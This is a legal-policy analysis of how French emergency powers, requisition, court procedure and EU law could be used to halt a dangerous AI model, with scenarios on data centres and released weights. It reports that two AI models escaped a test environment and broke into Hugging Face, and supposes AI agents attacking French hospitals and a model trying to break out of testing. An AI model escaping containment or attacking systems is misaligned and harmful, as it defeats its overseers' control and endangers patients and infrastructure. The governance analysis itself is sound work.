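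French courts would probably start from their rules on intelligence notes. The state must give the note to the claimant for comment. The judge checks that it sets out precise, detailed facts and that the claimant has not seriously challenged them. If the note lacks detail, the judge can ask the state for more and can hold a refusal against it. An evaluation summary saying only that a model "presents a serious cyber risk" should fail this test. A summary that described the type of target, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the success rate would have a good chance of passing.

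A company would be much better placed than the Domenjoud brothers to challenge the evidence, because it could rerun a test on its own model, while they could not recreate a meeting in a squat. It could show that the model succeeded only because the testers had switched off its safeguards, or that a rival model performs just as well. It would be a mistake for the company simply to deny the results, as Cédric Domenjoud did with the allegations against him.

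This advantage shrinks if the state withholds the tasks, because the developer can then only guess what to reproduce. An independent expert could run the tests for the court under confidentiality, but that would take longer than 48 hours. A law of January 2024 lets judges examine material without showing it to the other side in cases about certain measures against terrorism. A judge could not simply extend that exception to AI, since French procedure otherwise requires that both sides see the evidence. If the state kept the essential results from the company, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights would require strong safeguards to compensate. Joël Domenjoud won his case there partly because he had no such safeguards.

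The opposite problem is that the company knows more than the state, because it holds the usage records and the full results of its own tests. A judge can order the company to produce them, and refusing would damage its case. But if the records contain trade secrets or users' conversations, the parties could spend the first week arguing about who may read them.

### How certain must the danger be?

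The Strasbourg court allows preventive measures against people who have not yet done anything, but it requires an individual assessment and "concrete elements" that point to a continuing risk. It held that Joël Domenjoud's radical opinions and contact with violent activists were not enough. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, the state would have to show what the particular model can do and how that could plausibly lead to harm. The model's size would not be enough, nor would the fact that a similar model from another company had proved dangerous.

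The government might invoke the precautionary principle, which has constitutional rank in France and calls for provisional, proportionate measures when damage is uncertain but could be grave and irreversible. The principle covers damage to the environment, so it would rarely apply to a cyberattack. It also does not give authorities new powers. In 2011 the Conseil d'État ruled that mayors could not use it to regulate mobile-phone masts, because a statute had given that job to national authorities with the technical expertise. A prefect who halted a training run as a precaution would face the same objection if a statute had assigned that decision to another authority.

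Uncertainty mostly helps the state in urgent-liberty proceedings. If respected experts disagree about whether a model could disable a power grid, a judge will hesitate to call the halt manifestly unlawful after a hearing of a few hours. In an annulment case, the judge has time for expert evidence and reviews the order in full, but on the facts as they stood when the official signed it. A discovery six months later that the model was harmless would be a reason to lift the halt, but would not in itself make it unlawful.

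Losing the urgent case would be only weak evidence that a company would lose the final ruling. A developer two weeks from finishing a model might lose at first, wait a year and then win an annulment, but by then its competitors would have released a better model.

### Who pays if a halt ruins the company?

If the halt was unlawful, the company can claim damages, since French courts treat an unlawful decision as a fault. It must first ask the administration for the money and can sue if the administration refuses or does not reply. It must also show that the illegality caused the loss. If a court annulled an AI halt for having no fixed term, as in the TikTok case, the state would argue, probably correctly, that it owed nothing for the days a properly drafted order would have covered.

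Compensation is harder to obtain if the halt was lawful. French law sometimes compensates people for lawful acts, on the principle that nobody should bear an excessive share of the cost of a public benefit. The loss must be both abnormally serious and special, meaning that it falls on one person or a small group.

Two old cases show how compensation could work. A 1934 statute protecting dairy farmers banned cream substitutes, and the company La Fleurette had to stop making one. In 1938 the Conseil d'État awarded it compensation, noting that nobody had claimed the product was a danger to public health. In 1963 it awarded compensation to a souvenir seller in Gavarnie after the mayor lawfully rerouted pedestrians away from his shop.

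Halting one company's model would cause special harm, and if the company went bankrupt, the harm would certainly be serious. The remark about public health is the obstacle, because a government that halted a model would be saying that the product was dangerous, and courts are reluctant to make taxpayers compensate someone for the risks of their own business. The company would have a stronger claim if the danger came from elsewhere, for example if the state shut down a data centre because criminals had hacked one tenant's machines. The other tenants would have the strongest claims, because they had done nothing to create the danger. If the government halted every advanced model in France, however, the state could argue that the burden was no longer special.

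Compensation might come too late even for a company with a good claim. Judges can order an advance payment if the state's debt is not seriously in dispute, but a debt based on an "abnormal and special" loss nearly always is seriously disputed. A start-up with three months of cash would need to get the order suspended, because it would be in liquidation before any damages were paid. Parliament could solve this by writing compensation rules into any statute on AI halts, as it has done for requisitions.

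### When does the human rights convention require a derogation?

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state depart from many of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may take only the measures the situation strictly requires, and it must notify the Council of Europe of them and its reasons. France gave such notice in November 2015, but not for COVID-19 or the TikTok block.

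A well-designed halt would not need a derogation, because the Convention already allows proportionate limits on expression and property for reasons such as public safety, if they have a basis in law. A derogation would matter for a halt that went further, but the Domenjoud judgment suggests that it might cover little. France had justified its notice by the terrorist threat, and the court held that the notice covered only measures with a strong enough link to countering that threat, which Joël's house arrest lacked. A derogation notified for riots would therefore not cover an unrelated AI halt.

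The judgment also narrows what a government can do under the 1955 law. When a person poses a different threat from the one that led to the state of emergency, the Strasbourg court accepts house arrest only if the two threats are at least indirectly linked, and the link is strong enough to rule out abuse. In 2015 the link was the strain on the police. If ministers used an emergency declared over riots to confine an AI executive, they would have to show a similar link, for instance that the company's model was helping rioters or that the same overstretched officers had to deal with both the riots and the AI threat.

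France has tried to limit this European supervision. When it ratified the Convention in 1974, it made a reservation equating the grounds for a state of emergency with those in Article 15. On that basis, a French tribunal told Joël Domenjoud in 2016 that he could not rely on the Convention's freedom of movement. The Strasbourg court held that the reservation does not exempt the 1955 law from its supervision.

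### EU law and the gap left by New Caledonia

EU law also limits France's power to halt online services from other member states. Under the electronic commerce directive of 2000, an online service is regulated mainly by the country where its provider is established. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European customers through companies in Ireland, so Ireland is the home state for those services. France can still restrict such a service if it presents a serious and grave risk to public security or public health. It must first notify the European Commission and ask the home state to act. In an urgent case France can skip these steps, but it must then inform both as soon as possible.

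In November 2023, in a case about an Austrian law on online platforms, the EU Court of Justice held that this exception does not cover general rules for a whole category of services. A French decree suspending all chatbots above a certain capability would therefore fall outside the exception if it applied to providers in Ireland, and the government would have to name the service instead. The 2020 health regime, by contrast, required a general rule for its broadest business restrictions. The directive does not protect a French company like Mistral from its own government, or a company that serves France directly from the United States.

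The EU's AI Act would also be an obstacle to a halt. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. National authorities can take a dangerous system off their market, but they must tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The Commission is responsible for supervising general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. The Act largely does not cover research and development before release, so it would be less of an obstacle to stopping a training run.

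France would answer that the Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, but that exclusion would not cover a commercial chatbot. Whether the more general clause covers a halt is open to dispute. In October 2020, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net and others, the EU court ruled that a national-security aim does not by itself take a measure outside EU law when the measure imposes duties on private companies. The case concerned telecoms operators that had to store data about their customers.

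The Conseil d'État has not fully accepted this. In April 2021 it applied most of the EU court's ruling, but said it would set EU law aside if applying it left constitutional requirements such as national security without effective protection. It would presumably be reluctant to do so for a halt that the Commission had openly opposed and that France could have ordered through the Act's own procedures. It might set EU law aside if an attack were under way and the Commission were still deliberating.

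The TikTok ruling gives no guidance on these EU rules. The texts that the Conseil d'État listed at the head of its decision include the Constitution, the European Convention and the 1955 law, but no EU legislation. This is probably because the order applied in New Caledonia, which is not part of the EU but an associated overseas territory. EU law applies there only if the treaties or a specific text extend it, and the electronic commerce directive normally does not apply. The court did not give this explanation, and the claimants may never have raised the point. A Prime Minister who copied the TikTok order in mainland France, with a fixed term added, could satisfy every condition in that ruling and still lose because the government had not notified Ireland or the European Commission.

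## Which AI halts could France order in practice?

Even if every court upheld a French order, it could switch off only machines in France. The country has many data centres and is planning much larger ones for AI, but French companies control few of the leading models.

### The machines in France

France has about 300 data centres. The Paris region has 151 of them and 64% of their electrical power, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), an automated summary of a Le Monde article. These are the main sites for AI, plus the largest general data centre to open recently:

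| Site | Company | Power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris | Mistral | 44 MW | Partly running by June 2026 |
| Lisses, near Paris | CloudHQ | 120 MW | Opened in 2025 |
| Fouju, south-east of Paris | Campus AI (MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia) | 1,400 MW | First 3 of 12 buildings due in 2028 |
| Cambrai, northern France | Data4 | 1,000 MW | 400 MW expected by 2030 |
| Escaudain, northern France | Data4 | At least 700 MW | In development |
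| Bordeaux | Equinix | 250 to 380 MW | Due in 2028 |
| Béthune, northern France | Nebius | 240 MW | In development |
| Near Châteauroux | Google | 500 MW | Possible |

The figures for Bruyères-le-Châtel come from The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*, and those for Lisses and Châteauroux from Observatoire des multinationales' *Follow the money*. EY's *Etude d'impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2026) is the source for Cambrai, LeMagIT's *Datacenters pour l'IA* for Escaudain and Bordeaux, and the industry site Baxtel for Fouju and Béthune. Only ChatAI's *Mistral Brings New AI Infrastructure Online as France Expands Its AI Footprint* (2026) reports that Bruyères-le-Châtel is running, and it differs from the other accounts on the type and number of chips. Observatoire des multinationales calls Lisses the biggest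 site in France, but EDF's *Énergies des territoires* (2025) mentions one of 250 MW.

Cushman & Wakefield's *Le Renouveau du Data Center* (2026) puts the total capacity of data centres operating in the Paris market at 703 MW, and Fouju alone would have about twice that. Not every planned data centre will be built. Fouju faces six legal challenges from environmental groups. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d'euros pour son data center* reported in March 2026 that Mistral's partner Fluidstack had pulled out of Bruyères-le-Châtel, and that a project at Le Bosquel, one of the five largest on the government's list, had collapsed.

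Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, is the clearest case of a leading model that France could in practice order halted. The company trained it in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, and ran the preview version there too, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. Some of those data centres may be outside France, and Mistral is also building a campus in Sweden.

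No American or Chinese developer is publicly known to train a leading model in France. It is harder to tell where their models run for French users, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon have data centres near Paris but can also handle French requests in other countries. Microsoft has also agreed to use part of Mistral's European infrastructure, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). France could therefore stop some copies of a foreign model, but the developer would keep the weights and could serve French users from elsewhere.

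### Has anyone in France proposed it?

No French official, legislator or scholar seems to have publicly proposed using these emergency regimes against an AI system, although a remark in a law journal or a committee hearing could easily go unnoticed. French proposals on AI mostly concern checks before a system is released.

In September 2026 René Pilato, a deputy from La France insoumise, tabled a bill to create a national AI authority that would supervise tests of AI systems before they reach the French public. His assistant, Vincent Biton, told Oury (2026) in *Pour encadrer l'IA, La France insoumise convoque Isaac Asimov* that they wanted an uncompromising framework for stopping the development of AI that could harm humanity. Such a framework comes close to a power to halt AI, but it would be ordinary law rather than an emergency power.

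Two months later, a commission of nine experts recommended independent evaluations and a national protocol for "information crises" linked to AI, according to AFP's *IA générative* (2026). The protocol sounds more like a response to disinformation than a way to stop a model. Macron has also said the state should ban AI uses that endanger children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

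In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a developer lost control of a system. Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* reports that large developers would also have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop their most powerful systems. A French minister, by contrast, would have to use existing powers, and how well they work depends on where the machines are and whether anyone has been harmed yet.

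### Foreign agents attack French hospitals

Suppose an American company sells AI agents that run on its servers in Virginia. One Friday night, some of them start breaking into French hospitals' systems, and doctors lose access to patient records. Something similar happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in took a single weekend and involved tens of thousands of automated actions, according to Clubic.

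The fastest remedy would be a phone call to the provider, which can stop its own agents wherever they are. While officials waited for an answer, they could protect the hospitals. Under the cyber-crisis article of the Defence Code, the Prime Minister could order any hospitals and network operators on the secret list of vital operators to cut connections with the attacking machines. The government could also declare a national security alert, which would allow the health minister to order the other hospitals to disconnect their systems from the internet. These orders would not halt the AI, but they would bind French organisations that can act within minutes, and they would probably survive a court challenge.

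The government's best legal basis for halting the service in France would be exceptional circumstances. A state of emergency would not help much, because its power over online services covers only content that provokes or glorifies terrorism. The Prime Minister would sign an order, drafted to meet the conditions of the TikTok ruling, requiring internet access companies to block the service's addresses for 72 hours. A separate article of the order could require the provider to stop its agents from contacting French hospitals. The company's duty would be clear, but French officials could not enter a building in Virginia to enforce it.

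The order would have to block traffic in both directions. Preventing people in France from opening the chatbot would not stop agents in Virginia from connecting to a hospital in Lille, so the access companies would also have to block traffic coming from the agents' machines. They would still have to block traffic going out to the service, in case attack software already inside a hospital was getting instructions from the model. Even this might not work for long, because the agents could connect through hacked computers in Germany or in France itself.

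The block would be most likely to fail in court if it covered more than was needed to stop the attack. The government could not justify cutting off every French customer if the agents used a few addresses that nobody else needed, or if the provider had stopped the agents within an hour. EU rules on open internet access allow companies to filter traffic to protect networks and users' equipment, so a narrow filter would be easier to defend than a complete block. If the provider served France through an Irish company, the government would also have to inform Ireland and the European Commission as soon as possible.

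An urgent-applications judge would probably leave a 72-hour order in place while hospitals were under attack. Renewing it three or four times would be much riskier, especially if the agents had already found a way around it. Judges would then ask what the block was still achieving, and the government might be unable to show that it was achieving anything.

The state can also enter the attacking systems and neutralise the attack, under conditions set by the Prime Minister. French law might protect the officials involved, but American law would not, and entering a company's servers in Virginia could cause a diplomatic dispute. The government would have a stronger case if it did this only after the provider and the American authorities had failed to act.

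### A training run that has harmed nobody

The developer in the earlier example is two weeks from finishing a model that could disable power grids. It rents a third of the machines in a data centre near Paris. Tests of an early version have convinced the government of the danger, but the developer disagrees and refuses to stop.

The best legal basis would probably be a requisition under the Defence Code, because the state can use it against a foreseeable threat before any attack has started. After a meeting of the Council of Ministers, the President and the Prime Minister would sign a decree against the data-centre operator and the developer. The decree should require them to save a copy of the model, pause the run and give the state use of the machines, with the staff needed to operate them, for 14 days. It should also require the state to use the machines, for instance by letting INESIA,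 the French AI evaluation institute, test the saved version. The state would pay for the lost time.

Taking over a developer's training chips to test its model could easily fail in court, because testing a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, but a compressed version needs only four to run, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Thorough testing would take more than four, because evaluators run many copies at once and may train the model further to reveal hidden abilities, but the government would still struggle to explain why it needed several thousand. The developer would argue that the real aim was to stop the training run, and that the state could have tested a copy on a few machines while training continued.

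The government could answer that training itself was dangerous, but it would need evidence, for example that the model had tried to break out of its test environment. With such evidence, the Prime Minister alone could also rely on exceptional circumstances to order a pause of a few days. Without it, the state might win the urgent-liberty hearing and then lose the annulment case. Either way, ministers should ask Parliament for a statutory power on the day of the order.

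The order must also reach the people who control the machines, and different companies often control the building, the servers and the training run. At Bruyères-le-Châtel, Mistral plans both to train its own models and to run finished ones for users. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that the company also rents hardware through a platform called Mistral Compute, including whole servers that customers control themselves. An operator that rents out whole servers can cut off their power but may be unable to save the customer's work first. The decree should therefore bind the customer, who can save the work, as well as the operator.

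Equinix will rent out space in Bordeaux for customers' equipment, and says these customers could include Airbus and Mistral. If ordered to, Equinix could cut the power to one customer's equipment. Closing the building might stop Airbus's computing because of what another customer's machines, such as Mistral's, were doing.

Cutting off the electricity would be even less selective. The government would have to address the order to the grid operator, which controls the physical connection, rather than to the company that sells the electricity. At Fouju the grid operator is RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network. Alliancy's *Campus AI prépare jusqu'à 3 GW de capacité de calcul* names RTE as a partner in the project, along with the electricity company EDF and the fibre company Sipartech.

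The Fouju plan would put about a dozen data centres on one site and connect them to two 400,000-volt lines, according to the public-debate commission CNDP (2026). Mistral's first share is 96 MW (ChannelNews, *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*), or about 7% of the planned total. If the grid operator RTE cut both lines to stop a run on Mistral's share, it would also cut off the other 93%. A court would almost certainly reject this if technicians could switch off one building or one room instead.

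A halt would affect some customers the government would not want to cut off. The chip-machine maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the shipping group CMA CGM and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts have already bought computing capacity that Mistral has not yet built, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stopping one dangerous run could eventually delay ships and airline bookings.

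Cutting the fibre would do less damage to the machines but might not stop the run, which can continue without an outside connection if its data is already on site. The developer could also use the connection to move the run abroad. The four-chip version of Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit line could carry out of France in just over eight minutes. The files needed to resume training are many times larger, but sending them would still take only hours. If the requisition covered the chips but not the storage, the developer could obey the order to pause in Paris and resume training in Sweden.

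The state would not need emergency powers if the developer agreed to stop, and it has ways to persuade it. The public investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder in Campus AI and one of the lenders behind Mistral's data centre. But a request to stop is not a binding order, and a developer with no public investors could ignore it. The state also needs no emergency power to halt its own machines. Bird & Bird's *Overview of the French market and French legal framework* mentions one of these, a classified AI supercomputer that the armed forces ministry opened in September 2025.

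### The weights are already public

In the last case, a French company publishes a model's weights. A month later, researchers discover that the model can find and exploit flaws in the equipment that controls water treatment. The company agrees that this is serious, but thousands of people already have a copy.

The release of Mistral Large 4 shows how hard it is to recall such a model. Nothing public suggests that it is dangerous in this way, and I use it as an example only because its release is well documented. Mistral offered a preview through its servers on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. By the time Lautier wrote about the release, a third party, Unsloth, had published compressed copies, and Microsoft was offering the model on its cloud.

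Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, presented this as an advantage. He said nobody could ever cut off access to the model, because doing so is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. French coverage presented this favourably, as protection against an American cut-off. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi* (Rakt, 2026) described the model as a French cybersecurity AI that nobody can unplug. But if nobody can cut off access to the model, the French government can't either.

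The best legal basis would change with time. In the first hours after publication, the Prime Minister could rely on exceptional circumstances and order the company and the hosting site to remove the file for a few days. A month later, the state should probably go to a civil judge instead. Under a 2004 law on online services, the president of a civil court can order measures against harm caused by online content, and can address the order to anyone able to help. A file that anyone can download is plausibly content. Because this power exists, the state would also find it hard, once the first rush was over, to argue that no existing rule was adequate.

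The judge would sign that order, and it could last as long as the danger did. It should require the company to take down its copy and stop running the model for users, and require the hosting site to remove copies from other accounts. The state would have to show that the order was proportionate. In December 2025 the Paris court refused the state's request to suspend the shopping site Shein for three months, finding this disproportionate after Shein had withdrawn the illegal products. Removing one file is a much narrower measure than suspending a whole site, so the state would have a better chance of success.

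Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw it. Openly licensed models have lighter duties under the Act, unless they pose a "systemic risk". If the Commission were willing to act, its decision would cover the whole EU market and avoid a dispute over whether France had overstepped its powers.

The company's licence could help the state find others who offer the model. Mistral's terms for Large 4 require a commercial agreement with anyone who wants to sell it as a service. A company with similar terms would know its licensed resellers, and a court could order those within its reach to stop. That would cut off many ordinary users, who have no machine that can run such a model. The licence would not help the state find a criminal with a copy, who would not have signed an agreement.

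The authorities also have some leverage through hardware, though less each year. The official compressed version of Large 4 needs four data-centre chips, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. The state could ask French data centres to watch for customers using a banned model, but those that rent out whole servers might not be able to tell. Unsloth's smaller copies, at 233 to 378 gigabytes, can fit in the memory of a high-end desktop computer with 512 gigabytes. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability these copies lose. Mistral has said smaller models are coming, including one for laptops.

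If a removal order failed, the most likely reason would be that copies were already on foreign sites. The company could also argue that the order would hurt defenders most, because they obey the law. After the July attack, Hugging Face had to analyse the intrusion with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, because closed Western models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and did not help. A French hospital might be in the same position. The state could reply that removal would at least make it harder for new users to get a copy, and a court might accept that argument for a model that mainly helps amateurs.

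The government would need a statute, or Article 16 in an extreme crisis, to punish people for running the model. Even then, the police would have to find the copies, and the law would not apply to people running the model abroad.

The government would have had a much better chance of halting a model before publication. For the 23 days between the preview and the release of Large 4, Mistral presumably still controlled the weights, and people could use the model only through servers that blocked malicious requests. If tests had shown another company's model to be dangerous during such a period, an order postponing publication would have bound one company in Paris, left the weights where they were and cut off no other customer, though the courts would still have asked what law allowed it.
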